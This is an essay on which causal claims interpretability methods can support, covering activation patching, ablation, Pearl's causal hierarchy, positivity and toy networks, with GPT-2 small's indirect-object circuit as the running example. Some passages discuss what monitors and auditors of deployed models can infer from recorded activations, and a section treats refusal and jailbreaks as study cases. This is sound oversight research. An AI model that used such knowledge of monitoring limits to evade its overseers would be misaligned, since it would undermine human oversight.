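# What Interpretability Can Establish Causally Without Intervening on the Model

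## Forward passes, interventions and the kinds of evidence between them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through the computations of its internal parts. Its findings are usually causal claims that a particular component produces a particular behaviour. For instance, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributed one small grammatical skill of the language model GPT-2 small to 26 of its components.

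Researchers usually test such a claim by activation patching: they overwrite a value inside the running network and see how the output changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) treats the method as central to the field but shows that patching one component at a time can miss interactions between components. Patching is also slow, because every component needs its own run. Faster methods don't intervene on the network. They use the values from an ordinary run, the network's weights (the numbers fixed by training), or gradients. Which causal claims these methods can support depends on what each one measures, and understanding that requires knowing the parts of the network.

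### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues named this task indirect object identification, after Mary's grammatical role. Researchers have studied it so often that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made it one of the four tasks in *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods.

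The model is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. For each token it holds a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token and its position. Twelve layers then work on the stream in turn, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). These parts only ever add to the stream; they never replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, build their analysis on this property. The stream is a running sum, so that at the end, apart from some constant terms,

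final stream = token and position encoding + outputs of 144 heads + outputs of 12 MLP layers

Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. The query-key part of a head determines how much weight the head gives each token. It computes a query vector from the stream at the current token and a key vector from the stream at each token up to that point, takes the dot product of the query with every key, and uses the softmax function to convert the results into attention weights that sum to one. The value-output part determines what information the head moves. It multiplies the stream at each token by two fixed matrices, averages the results according to the attention weights, and adds that average to the current token's stream. If an analyst holds the attention weights fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the streams it draws on, and much of the evidence that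 takes little compute to gather depends on this linearity.

An MLP layer processes each token separately. It passes the stream through simple nonlinear units called neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small) and adds the result back. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out of most of their analysis because they had had much less success understanding them.

The model normalises the stream before each of these parts reads it, and once more at the end. It shifts the numbers to a mean of zero, divides them by their spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. Because the divisor depends on the whole stream, the separate contributions no longer add up exactly unless the analyst treats the divisor as a constant.

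The model then multiplies the normalised final stream by one last matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. Softmax turns logits into probabilities. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, an example notebook for a software library that exposes a model's internals, runs GPT-2 small on a close variant of the sentence about Mary and John. "Mary" receives a logit of 18.09 (a probability of 70%) and "John" 15.35 (4.5%). The usual metric for the task is the logit difference, in this case 2.74. It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, so anything that raises both logits equally, such as whatever makes the model expect a name, cancels out. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

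### One patch, step by step

Suppose an analyst suspects that head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) supplies the name "Mary". The experiment below takes the form that *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes.

1. Clean run. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and save its activations, meaning the internal values it computes along the way.
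2. Counterfactual run. Run it on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". (Many papers call this the corrupted prompt.) Measure the logit difference, still as "Mary" minus "John"; it should now be negative.
3. Overwrite. Start the counterfactual run again, and when the computation reaches head 9.9 at the last token, put in the output that the head had in the clean run.
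4. Recompute. Let everything after that point run as usual on the altered stream: the rest of the network up to the logits.
5. Compare. See how far the logit difference has moved from its counterfactual value towards its clean one.

Zhang and Nanda express the last step as a fraction:

score = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

The TransformerLens notebook has a pair of prompts with almost the same wording. The logit difference between the two names is 3.34 on the clean prompt and −3.20 on the counterfactual prompt. A patch scores 1 if it fully restores the clean logit difference, and a negative score means that it pushed the answer further towards the wrong name. A patch that brought the two names to a near tie, with a logit difference of about 0.07, would score 0.5.

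Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, patched every head of GPT-2 small at the last token in this way, but with counterfactual prompts that used a different pair of names. Recovery was largest for heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, and strongly negative for head 10.7. Wang and colleagues had already singled out these heads.

The choice of counterfactual prompt matters as much as the choice of component, because a patch can only detect parts of the model that respond differently to the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares several variants of the sentence. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" traces where the model keeps the identity and position of the indirect object. Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones removes the pattern entirely, so patching picks up every part that the task depends on.

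An analyst can also patch the entire residual stream instead of a single head. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda swaps the second name and patches the stream one layer and one token at a time. In the early layers, only patches at the second name restore the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves directly to the last token. These results show clearly where the information travels, but not what the model does with it.

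The overwriting can also go in the other direction, with counterfactual activations put into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a different test, because it shows what is necessary for the behaviour, while the first direction shows what is enough to restore it.

### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a behaviour. In rough outline, the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for this task starts with heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the last token, where it shifts the attention of the name mover heads (9.9, 9.6 and 10.0) away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it towards the output.

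Researchers test circuits with ablation, an intervention that replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the specific prompt, either zero or an average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues preferred averages because zeros gave them noisy results and later parts of the network may depend on a component's typical output as a constant. They averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and discards the information about who gave what to whom. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, 87% of the logit difference remained.

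Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, which Wang and colleagues named backup name movers, took over. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) saw no drop in their replication in *MURANO*, where the logit difference went from 3.484 to 3.520. Yet in a patching sweep in the same study, with every other attention head frozen at its clean value, the same three heads had the strongest effects of any that support the right answer. The two results are compatible because the other heads could compensate during the ablation but not while frozen. This is close to the distinction between a total and a direct effect. Neither experiment can settle whether "head 9.9 causes the answer", because that claim doesn't specify which kind of effect is meant.

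### What counts as an intervention on the model

A network is a set of structural equations, each of which computes one activation from its direct causes. The weights and the architecture supply these equations, and for a given input they leave nothing to chance. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper on how to evaluate causal claims about networks, the 2026 definition of an intervention is a change to one or more of them. In patching and ablation, the equation for the chosen activation gives way to a fixed value. An intervention on the model thus overwrites an internal value during a run and lets everything downstream recompute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write its effect in the notation of causal inference:

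effect = m( M(x | do(a ← a′)) ) − m( M(x) )

Here M is the model, x the prompt, m a measure such as the logit difference, a the activation being tested, and a′ the value of that activation on the other prompt.

Three other operations look similar and give different answers. A toy network with a single number as its input is enough to separate them:

h = 2x

g = max(0, h − 3)

y = g + x

On the input x = 1, h is 2, g is 0 and the output y is 1. On x = 3, h is 6, g is 3 and y is 6. If we keep x at 1 but patch h to 6, its value on the second input, g becomes 3 and y rises by 3, from 1 to 4.

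Changing the prompt changes x itself, which gives y = 6. This is a valid experiment on the input, but it changes both h and the direct contribution of x, so the rise of 5 can't be attributed to h alone. In the sentence about Mary and John, swapping the second name can alter every activation from that token onwards. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accordingly lists prompt perturbations separately from patching and ablation, as a method for questions about inputs.

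A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to an activation, taken at the activation's actual value. Computing it doesn't overwrite the activation. The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and using it to predict the effect of a large one is a guess about the shape of the function. For example, the function g is flat at h = 2, so the gradient there is zero and a linear extrapolation predicts no change when h moves from 2 to 6, although the true change is 3.

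Local recomputation evaluates one component's own equation on altered inputs without running the rest of the network. Putting h = 6 into the equation for g gives the exact value of g, 3, but not the value of y. Finding y takes only one more addition here, but in a transformer the remaining computation can span many layers. Kramár and colleagues use local recomputation in a method that needs less computation. They combine a head's queries from one prompt with its keys from the other, recompute the attention weights exactly, and then use gradients to approximate the effect on the output.

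### What each kind of evidence costs

The natural unit of computation is the forward pass, one ordinary run of the network from input to output. Nanda estimates that a backward pass, which computes the gradient of the output with respect to every activation at once, takes about twice as much computation.

| Evidence | Example on the indirect-object task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only | Head 9.9 gives the indirect object 0.81 of its attention on average (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | One forward pass per prompt, for all components |
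| Activations with weights | Feed a name's early stream through a name mover's value-output matrices and on to the logits; the same name lands in the top five over 95% of the time (Wang and colleagues) | One forward pass per prompt, plus some matrix products |
| Weights only | Multiply a head's value-output matrices with the model's input and output matrices to see which tokens it would promote after attending to "Mary" (Elhage and colleagues) | No passes |
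| Gradients | Estimate the effect of patching each head in turn (Nanda) | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, for all components |
| Interventions | Overwrite the output of head 9.9 and recompute | One forward pass per component and prompt pair, after the runs that record the activations |

Bayat Makou and colleagues call evidence from recording and attribution (scoring how much a component contributed to an output) correlational unless an intervention backs it up. That label fits the first row better than the second, because someone with the weights knows the rule a component follows, even on inputs it never received, and a log of past activations doesn't contain that rule.

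The patching in the last row takes little compute on a small model. Munigety's patching stage took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. But the number of forward passes grows with the number of components and tokens. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so patching each of the 144 heads at each token takes 2,016 forward passes, and patching each neuron takes about 516,000, all for one pair of prompts. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues put the number of neuron patches at 2.7 billion. Nanda estimated that the gradient method is about 30,000 times faster than patching when testing only the heads of GPT-2 XL on 100 tokens.

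Even these figures assume that the behaviour shows up in the next token. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a sweep over models that write out a long answer, which meant generating up to 4,096 new tokens for every patch. The sweep covered only three components per layer and 215 test cases, but it still took from a few hours for a model of 1.7 billion parameters to roughly a day per model on one data-centre GPU. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the extra forward pass per measurement as the main drawback of patching.

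The evidence available to people who oversee large models depends on how much compute patching takes. A company that serves a model to the public can keep the activations from every request, since the model computes them anyway, but it can't rerun the model thousands of times per request. An auditor with a few weeks before a release can rerun the model more often but still has to choose which components to patch. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all components by an estimate that takes little compute, then patching those at the top. A component that the estimate wrongly ranks near the bottom may never be patched.

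So either way, much of the evidence will be of the kinds in the table that are easier to obtain, and it matters which causal claims each kind can support. For example, one could claim that head 9.9 attends to "Mary", that it raises the logit of "Mary", or that the model would have answered "John" without it. Recorded activations are enough to establish the first claim. The second also requires the model's weights. Overseers most want to make claims like the third, but the ablations suggest that it is false for most sentences.

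## The causal hierarchy and what recorded activations cannot show

Long before anyone looked for circuits in language models, researchers in other fields had to distinguish what they recorded from what would have happened otherwise. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the standard account of this difference, sorting causal questions into three levels.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the levels for any system of structural equations. Such a system has background variables, whose values come from outside it and vary at random. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats the input as a neural network's only background variable.

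For two variables X and Y, the levels are:

- Association, P(y | x): how probable is Y = y among the cases where X happens to equal x?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how probable is Y = y if someone sets X to x?
- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′): given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′, how probable is it that Y would have been y had X been x?

Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy* adds that randomised trials can estimate interventional quantities, while counterfactual quantities require the structural equations or at least some of their properties.

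A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much results can differ between the levels. In an imagined population, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease. Nearly all of these patients also have high blood pressure, which nobody else has, and doctors give a drug mostly to people with that symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Among patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave it to everybody, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The treated patients do well because most of them are resistant. At the counterfactual level, about 2% of the patients who go untreated and die would have lived if they had taken the drug. No trial can check that figure directly, because it would require treating patients who have already died untreated.

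### Refusal at each level

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the hierarchy to refusal, in which a language model turns down a harmful request. Suppose a researcher labels a set of prompts by whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0), and records h, the activations at one layer.

The associational question is whether h predicts refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, refusal is decodable from this layer, meaning that a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) could detect it. According to Joshi and colleagues, this doesn't justify claiming that the model represents refusal at this layer or that the layer computes it. Earlier layers may encode another concept, such as a mention of a weapon in the prompt, that affects h and also affects the refusal by a route that bypasses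 h. In that case, h could predict refusal perfectly even though overwriting it would not change whether the model refuses.

To reach the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites h with a fixed value h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. A difference shows that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that h is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will persist under new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

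A counterfactual question is about one run. For example, a particular jailbreak x₀ produced activations h₀ and a harmful answer, and the researcher wants to know which h̃ would have made the model refuse. Unlike a patient, a network can be rerun under the same conditions. The researcher can run x₀ again with h overwritten (and with the same random seed, if the model samples its words), and the result is the counterfactual outcome for that patch. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable, but that is right only for patches nobody has run.

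Joshi and colleagues trace many overstated findings to confusion about the estimand, the exact quantity that a claim is about. Decodability is one estimand and the effect of overwriting h is another. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. A record of how well h predicts refusal allows many values for the effect of overwriting h. *What's your Use Case?* (2023) had already used the hierarchy to break claims about language models into parts that need different tests.

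### The causal hierarchy theorem

The refusal case is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, no level of the hierarchy collapses to a lower one. A higher level collapses to a lower one, for a given system, if every model that matches the system on all the lower-level facts also matches it on all the higher-level facts. If intervention collapsed to association, for example, we could answer every question about interventions from correlations alone.

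"Almost all" here means all except a set of Lebesgue measure zero. The models have finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and the theorem treats them as points in a finite-dimensional space, counting two models as the same point if they agree on every counterfactual. The points at which some level collapses take up no volume in this space, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. A model drawn at random from a smooth distribution therefore has probability zero of being one of them.

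The step from association to intervention has no exceptions, so it doesn't matter for this step that a trained network isn't a random draw. If the variables in a system depend on each other at all, one can build a second system with the same observed probabilities in which a single hidden background variable sets every variable and none of them affects any other. If the variables are all independent, one can add an effect that leaves no trace in the observed data. Exceptions arise only in the step from intervention to counterfactuals.

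In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a version that doesn't use volume, in which the cases where experiments settle all counterfactuals form a meager set. A meager set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that the set misses. In the topology they use, the open sets are exactly the hypotheses that statistical tests could verify given unlimited data, and a meager set contains no open set except the empty one. So data, even from unlimited experiments, cannot verify any assumption strong enough to derive arbitrary counterfactuals from experiments.

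Fully deterministic systems are among the exceptions that Ibeling and Icard identify. A network with its prompt held fixed is such a system, so patching x₀ answers the counterfactual question about x₀. Sampling could never establish that a system is deterministic, but an engineer knows it from how the network is built. However, determinism does not make it possible to infer the effects of interventions from associations alone, and Ibeling and Icard confirm that intervention never collapses to association without assumptions.

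With assumptions, it sometimes does. Bareinboim and colleagues show that if the analyst knows which variables feed into which, and no hidden variable affects two of them, then observational data determine every interventional probability. One formula for this is known as adjustment:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z stands for all the variables that X doesn't affect. Applying this formula to a neural network can go wrong, even though the architecture shows what feeds into what and a researcher can record every activation. Two very small networks are enough to show the problem.

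### Two networks with the same recordings

Networks A and B take an input x that is either 0 or 1. Both compute h1 = x and h2 = x. Network A outputs h1, and network B outputs h2.

Every value in both networks is 0 when x = 0 and 1 when x = 1, so a complete log of activations and outputs is the same for A and B. But if we run both on x = 0 and patch h1 to 1, network A outputs 1, while network B still outputs 0 because it ignores h1.

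A and B aren't the only candidates, either. A rule that computes the output from h1 and h2 has to cover four combinations of values, and the log contains only two of them, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two missing combinations can each lead to either output, so four rules fit the log perfectly:

| Output rule | Output on x = 0 and x = 1 | x = 0, h1 patched to 1 | x = 1, h1 patched to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
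| h1 (network A) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 (network B) | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 AND h2 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 OR h2 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

h1 is necessary but not sufficient for an output of 1 under the AND rule, and sufficient but not necessary under the OR rule. Ordinary runs will never distinguish any two of the four rules, but two patches are enough to distinguish all four, and someone with the weights could look the rule up.

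### Why more data cannot help

Applying the adjustment formula to h1, with the input x in the role of z, gives

P(y = 1 | do(h1 = 1)) = P(y = 1 | h1 = 1, x = 0) P(x = 0) + P(y = 1 | h1 = 1, x = 1) P(x = 1)

The last part is easy to estimate. The first part is how often the output is 1 in runs where h1 = 1 and x = 0. There are no such runs, so estimating this probability from the log would mean dividing zero by zero. The patch creates the state h1 = 1, h2 = 0, which never occurs without it.

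Causal inference calls the missing condition positivity. Every value of the treatment (here h1) must have some chance of occurring with every combination of values of the confounders, the variables that influence both treatment and outcome. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) considers a graph with the same structure, in which Z affects X and Y, X affects Y, and the analyst observes all three. Adjusting for Z identifies the effect of X on Y if positivity holds, but the effect isn't identifiable otherwise. The paper also warns that positivity can contradict an assumption that some variables are deterministic. The two always conflict for h1 and x, because x determines h1 and so P(h1 | x) can only be 0 or 1.

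*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes a deterministic form of the condition from a stochastic one. Roughly, a combination may be missing because it can't occur in the population, or because it didn't turn up in the sample. A bigger sample helps only in the second case, so it can't supply h1 = 1 with h2 = 0, which can't occur.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give a lower bound on the resulting error. The bound depends on how often two models that both fit the observations perfectly can disagree about the outcomes of interventions. For any method of learning from the observations, there is a possible true system on which the expected error rate is at least half the largest such disagreement. For example, if the interventions start from x = 0 and patch either h1 or h2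 to 1, networks A and B disagree on both patches. Their disagreement is 100%, so the lower bound is 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, and recording more runs does not reduce it.

They also demonstrate the problem on trained networks. Their image classifiers learned from 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink was correlated with the size of the number. The networks made no errors on similar held-out pictures. When the experimenters edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which colour-based labels disagree with shape-based ones. These edits changed the images rather than the networks' internals, but the problem has the same cause. In the original pictures, shape and colour never indicated different answers.

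Recordings can sometimes identify the effect of a patch. Suppose the toy networks took two separate input bits, with h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. Four prompts would then produce all four combinations of h1 and h2, and the log would be enough to determine the output rule without any patching. So for a real network, the question is whether the state a patch creates also occurs in some ordinary run. In GPT-2 small, patching head 9.9 produces a residual stream that combines that head's output from one prompt with everything else from another. There is no reason to expect any prompt to produce exactly this combination.

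*Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) shows that identification also fails in general for continuous values without positivity conditions, and that a formula can hold with probability one yet fail at particular values. This matters for patching because a patch always sets particular values. An analyst who assumes that the network responds smoothly could still extrapolate from similar recorded states, but the conclusion would then depend on that assumption as much as on the recordings.

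### What varying the prompt adds

Changing the prompt is an intervention on the input, not on the model. Nothing inside the network influences the prompt, and nothing else varies between runs, so observing an input and setting it give the same distribution over outputs, P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x). Two ordinary runs therefore identify the effect of swapping one prompt for another on the output and on every activation. In networks A and B, changing x from 0 to 1 raises h1, h2 and the output by 1 each.

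The prompt could be used to estimate h1's effect on the output if it met the conditions for an instrumental variable. Economists and epidemiologists use such variables to estimate the effect of a treatment. If a lottery offers a drug to some patients and not to others, an analyst can divide the lottery's effect on health by its effect on how many people take the drug, and interpret the result as the drug's effect. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) lists the conditions. The instrument must be independent of hidden causes of the outcome, it must shift the treatment (relevance), and it must affect the outcome only through the treatment (exclusion).

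A prompt the researcher chooses meets the independence condition, and the recordings show whether it shifts the activation. The method fails on the exclusion condition. In both toy networks the ratio is 1/1 = 1, which is the correct effect of h1 in network A. In network B the true effect is 0, because the change reached the output through h2.

The estimated size of an effect can also be wrong. In the earlier example, where h = 2x and x also affects y directly, changing the input raised h by 4 and y by 5, which suggests an effect of 1.25 per unit of h. Patching h by the same amount raised y by only 3, or 0.75 per unit.

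To see when the method does work, write the output as y = F(h, r), where h is the activation under study and r is everything else at the same depth that carries information from the prompt to the output. Patching the value of h from prompt x′ into a run on prompt x gives

F( h(x′), r(x) )

and an ordinary run on x′ gives

F( h(x′), r(x′) )

If r is the same on both prompts, these two outputs are equal, and the difference between the two ordinary outputs is exactly the effect of the patch. The patched state then occurs naturally in the run on x′, so positivity isn't a problem either. If r differs, the outputs match only if the difference doesn't matter. Recordings can show that r is the same on two prompts, but not that a difference in r doesn't matter, which is where A and B differ.

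The condition always holds when h is the entire residual stream at every token after some layer. Nothing is left over for r, so patching in the whole stream from x′ must produce the output for x′. A researcher can know this without running the experiment, but can't learn from it what any individual head does. For a single head such as 9.9, r includes name mover 9.6, which is in the same layer and responds to the same swap of names.

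One could try to argue for exclusion case by case. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023) does so for image classifiers given adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier fail. Its instrument is a variation in the features at an internal layer, and its treatment is the adversarial features at that layer. The paper fed each alone through the rest of the network, for three architectures on three datasets. Accuracy was between 21.5% and 56.7% with the adversarial features, and 0.0% every time with the variation. The paper concludes that the instrument has no direct influence on the output, but that doesn't follow from these results. In a network with the AND rule, h1 alone also never produces an output of 1, yet it directly influences the output whenever h2 is on. Feeding chosen features into the later layers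 is also already an intervention on the model, which the instrument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Observed categories and causal categories

One positive result seems to promise more. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, study how to group a huge number of detailed states, such as all possible images, into a few categories that matter causally. Their system has an input I, an output J that depends on it, and possibly a hidden variable H that affects both. They define two ways of grouping the values of I:

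- i₁ and i₂ belong to the same observational class if P(J | I = i₁) = P(J | I = i₂).
- i₁ and i₂ belong to the same causal class if setting I to i₁ and setting I to i₂ give the same distribution of J.

The causal coarsening theorem states that, except in cases of measure zero, the causal classes are a coarsening of the observational ones, so an experiment may show that two observational classes should be merged but never that one should be split. A researcher can therefore sort the inputs from observation alone, run one experiment per class instead of one per input, and merge the classes that have the same effect.

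If the theorem covered neural networks, an analyst could at least use recordings to find which activation values have the same effect. To test this, let I be h1, J be the output, and H be the network's input x. In networks A and B, h1 = 0 and h1 = 1 go with different outputs, so there are two observational classes. These are also two causal classes in A, but they merge into one in B because setting h1 has no effect there. Both outcomes agree with the theorem, so the analyst can't use it to tell A from B.

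A third network is an exception to the rule. Let h1 = x and h2 = x as before, and let the output be h1 − h2. In ordinary runs the output is always 0, whatever h1 is, so 0 and 1 form a single observational class. But setting h1 to 1 gives an output of 1 when x = 0, and setting h1 to 0 gives −1 when x = 1. The two values have different effects, so an experiment separates them even though they are in the same observational class.

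The proof shows why the theorem doesn't rule this out. Chalupka and colleagues hold the causal probabilities fixed and let P(i | h), the probability of each input value given the hidden variable, vary freely between 0 and 1. Two values with different effects can then look the same in the observations only if these probabilities satisfy a particular polynomial equation, whose solutions have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume. In a deterministic network, P(h1 | x) is always 0 or 1. These networks are all at the corners of the space, which also have measure zero, so a claim about everything outside a set of measure zero needn't hold for any of them.

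Adding a little noise to the third network would restore positivity, and the theorem would apply again. Suppose x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and h1 differs from x once in a thousand runs. The output is then 1 in one of every thousand runs with h1 = 1, and never when h1 = 0, so the observational class splits as it should.

Treating the weights as the random quantities isn't enough to rescue the result. With an output of a·h1 + b·h2, the two terms cancel exactly only if a + b = 0, which has probability zero for weights drawn from a smooth distribution. But Chalupka and colleagues proved a different theorem, and training doesn't draw weights at random. It can produce components that work against each other, as head 10.7 works against the name movers in GPT-2 small. Even without cancellation, the saving in experiments would mostly disappear. Activations in a real network take so many values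 that nearly every prompt would form its own observational class, so the researcher would again need about one experiment per prompt.

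## What the weights settle without running an experiment

No recording can distinguish network A from network B, but a reader can tell them apart by their output rules. GPT-2 small is far larger, but its code and weights also fully specify how each activation is computed from earlier ones. Someone who has the weights may therefore not need an experiment for every causal claim.

### The argument from known equations

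The argument has three premises.

1. A trained network is a deterministic program, and its architecture and weights supply all of its structural equations.
2. An intervention replaces the equation for the chosen activation with a constant and leaves every other equation as it was.
3. If no variable feeds back into itself, the equations have exactly one solution for each setting of the background variables.

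The model's equations, the prompt and the inserted value together determine the result of any patch, whether or not anyone runs it. An analyst who has all three needs no more information and only has to compute the result. Similarly, the rules of arithmetic determine the product of two 1,000-digit numbers before anyone multiplies them.

Ibeling and Icard prove that the solution is unique when a system has no loops and each variable has finitely many direct causes. A transformer meets both conditions, because each layer takes input only from earlier layers.

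This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which limits what anyone can infer about a higher level from a lower one. A person with the weights starts from the structural model, which determines all three levels.

### Objections to the argument

Working out the equations for one prompt and one inserted value is equivalent to running that patch. It takes the same multiplications, so it saves no computation. It becomes useful when one derivation covers many patches. The toy network from earlier had h = 2x, g = max(0, h − 3) and y = g + x. Since g is 0 whenever h is at most 3, patching h to any such value gives y = x, whatever the input. This derivation covers infinitely many patches, which no finite number of runs could do.

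The argument also covers only quantities that have an equation, such as the output of a head or a neuron. It doesn't cover concepts such as honesty, which no line of GPT-2's code computes. If an analyst picks a direction in the residual stream and calls it honesty, the equations determine what moving the stream along that direction would do, but showing that the name is right takes further evidence. Joshi and colleagues point out that such a label depends on which examples the analyst contrasted. If the honest examples were also the formal ones, "formality" would fit the direction equally well.

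A monitor that receives activations but no weights can't use the argument, just as someone with only the log of networks A and B can't. A monitor without the weights of the earlier layers could still compute the result of any patch to the residual stream after a given layer, if it had the weights of the later layers and a recording of the residual stream at that point for every token.

Finally, language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they compute. This randomness enters after the logits, so it doesn't affect what a patch does to the next token's logits. If the operator has stored the random seed, the draw is another background value, and the equations determine the chosen token too. Without the seed, the equations still determine the probability of every token under the patch. In principle the same is true of long answers, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially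 with length, so in practice an analyst would have to estimate these probabilities by sampling. Rounding is a smaller complication, which arises when parallel hardware adds the same numbers in a different order from run to run and can change the last digits of the result.

### Counterfactuals without hidden noise

Intervening on a system can't always settle counterfactuals about it when something that varies between runs stays hidden. Ibeling and Icard illustrate this with two fair coins. The first coin sets X, and Y is 1 if X matches the second coin and 0 otherwise. In a randomised trial, Y is 1 half the time whatever value the experimenter gives X, so X seems to have no effect. Yet in each run, changing X would have flipped Y. A system in which Y copies the second coin would give the same trial results, although changing X would never change Y. Rerunning each system with a different X and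 the second coin's result unchanged would distinguish them.

In a network, the prompt and the random seed take the place of the coins. An operator can store both, so rerunning the jailbreak prompt with the same seed and a patch shows what that run would have produced under the patch.

Joshi and colleagues are more sceptical. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have output if its layer-5 activations had come from a prompt about the Colosseum. Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps. Abduction infers the background factors behind the observed run, action changes the variable in question, and prediction computes the new outcome with those factors held fixed. They argue that activation patching performs only the action step, because abduction and prediction require a structural model of how the hidden variables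 interact. They add that anyone making a counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed, and that an answer about one run doesn't carry over to other inputs.

Counterfactuals about activations don't require abduction, the step of inferring unobserved variables, because the prompt is on record and the weights are the structural model. Rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activations therefore completes the counterfactual calculation. Joshi and colleagues' list of open questions includes when patching coincides with counterfactual conditioning in transformers. For heads, neurons and layers, the known equations imply that the two always coincide, given a stored prompt and seed.

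Their other reasons are stronger. Anyone who claims that the model would have failed without the name movers must specify whether the backup name movers can change their output in response, and a result for one prompt does not establish what happens on others. For concepts, even the point about abduction applies again, because nobody has an equation for "the model recognised that the request was harmful".

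Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half allow a stronger reading than the evidence supports. A common pattern was describing patching results with words like "encodes" or "the circuit". If the argument from known equations is right, counterfactual wording is acceptable for a claim about one activation in one run, but "encodes" makes a claim about a concept and "the circuit" implies that there is only one.

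### Effects that the architecture rules out

Some causal claims follow from the architecture alone. GPT-2's causal mask sets each token's attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero. Only attention moves information between tokens, so after the first layer, the residual stream at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The same restriction applies in every later layer, so this remains true through the last one. A change at one token therefore has no effect on any activation or prediction at earlier tokens, for any prompt and any weights.

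This can save a lot of patching. The two prompts about Mary and John first differ at the tenth of their 14 tokens. All activations at the first nine tokens are the same in both runs, so patching them changes nothing, which rules out 1,296 of the 2,016 head patches. Heads in the last layer can affect the predicted name only at the final token, because no later layer can move their output there from earlier tokens, which rules out another 48. Only the remaining 672 patches, a third of the total, can affect the predicted name.

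The ranks of the weight matrices rule out further effects. A head in GPT-2 small first reduces the 768 numbers of the stream to 64 and then expands the result to 768 again. Leaving out constant bias terms, its output is

output = Σ_j a_j M s_j

where s_j is the normalised stream at token j, a_j is the attention weight on that token, and M is the combined value-output matrix. Each M s_j lies in the column space of M, the set of all vectors that M can produce, and so does any weighted sum of them. This space has at most 64 dimensions, so the head can't write in the other 704, whatever it attends to.

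For example, suppose the stream has only three numbers, and M copies the first into the first and second positions. The head then always writes (c, c, 0) for some number c. No prompt or patch to an earlier component can make it write to the third position or write different amounts to the first two.

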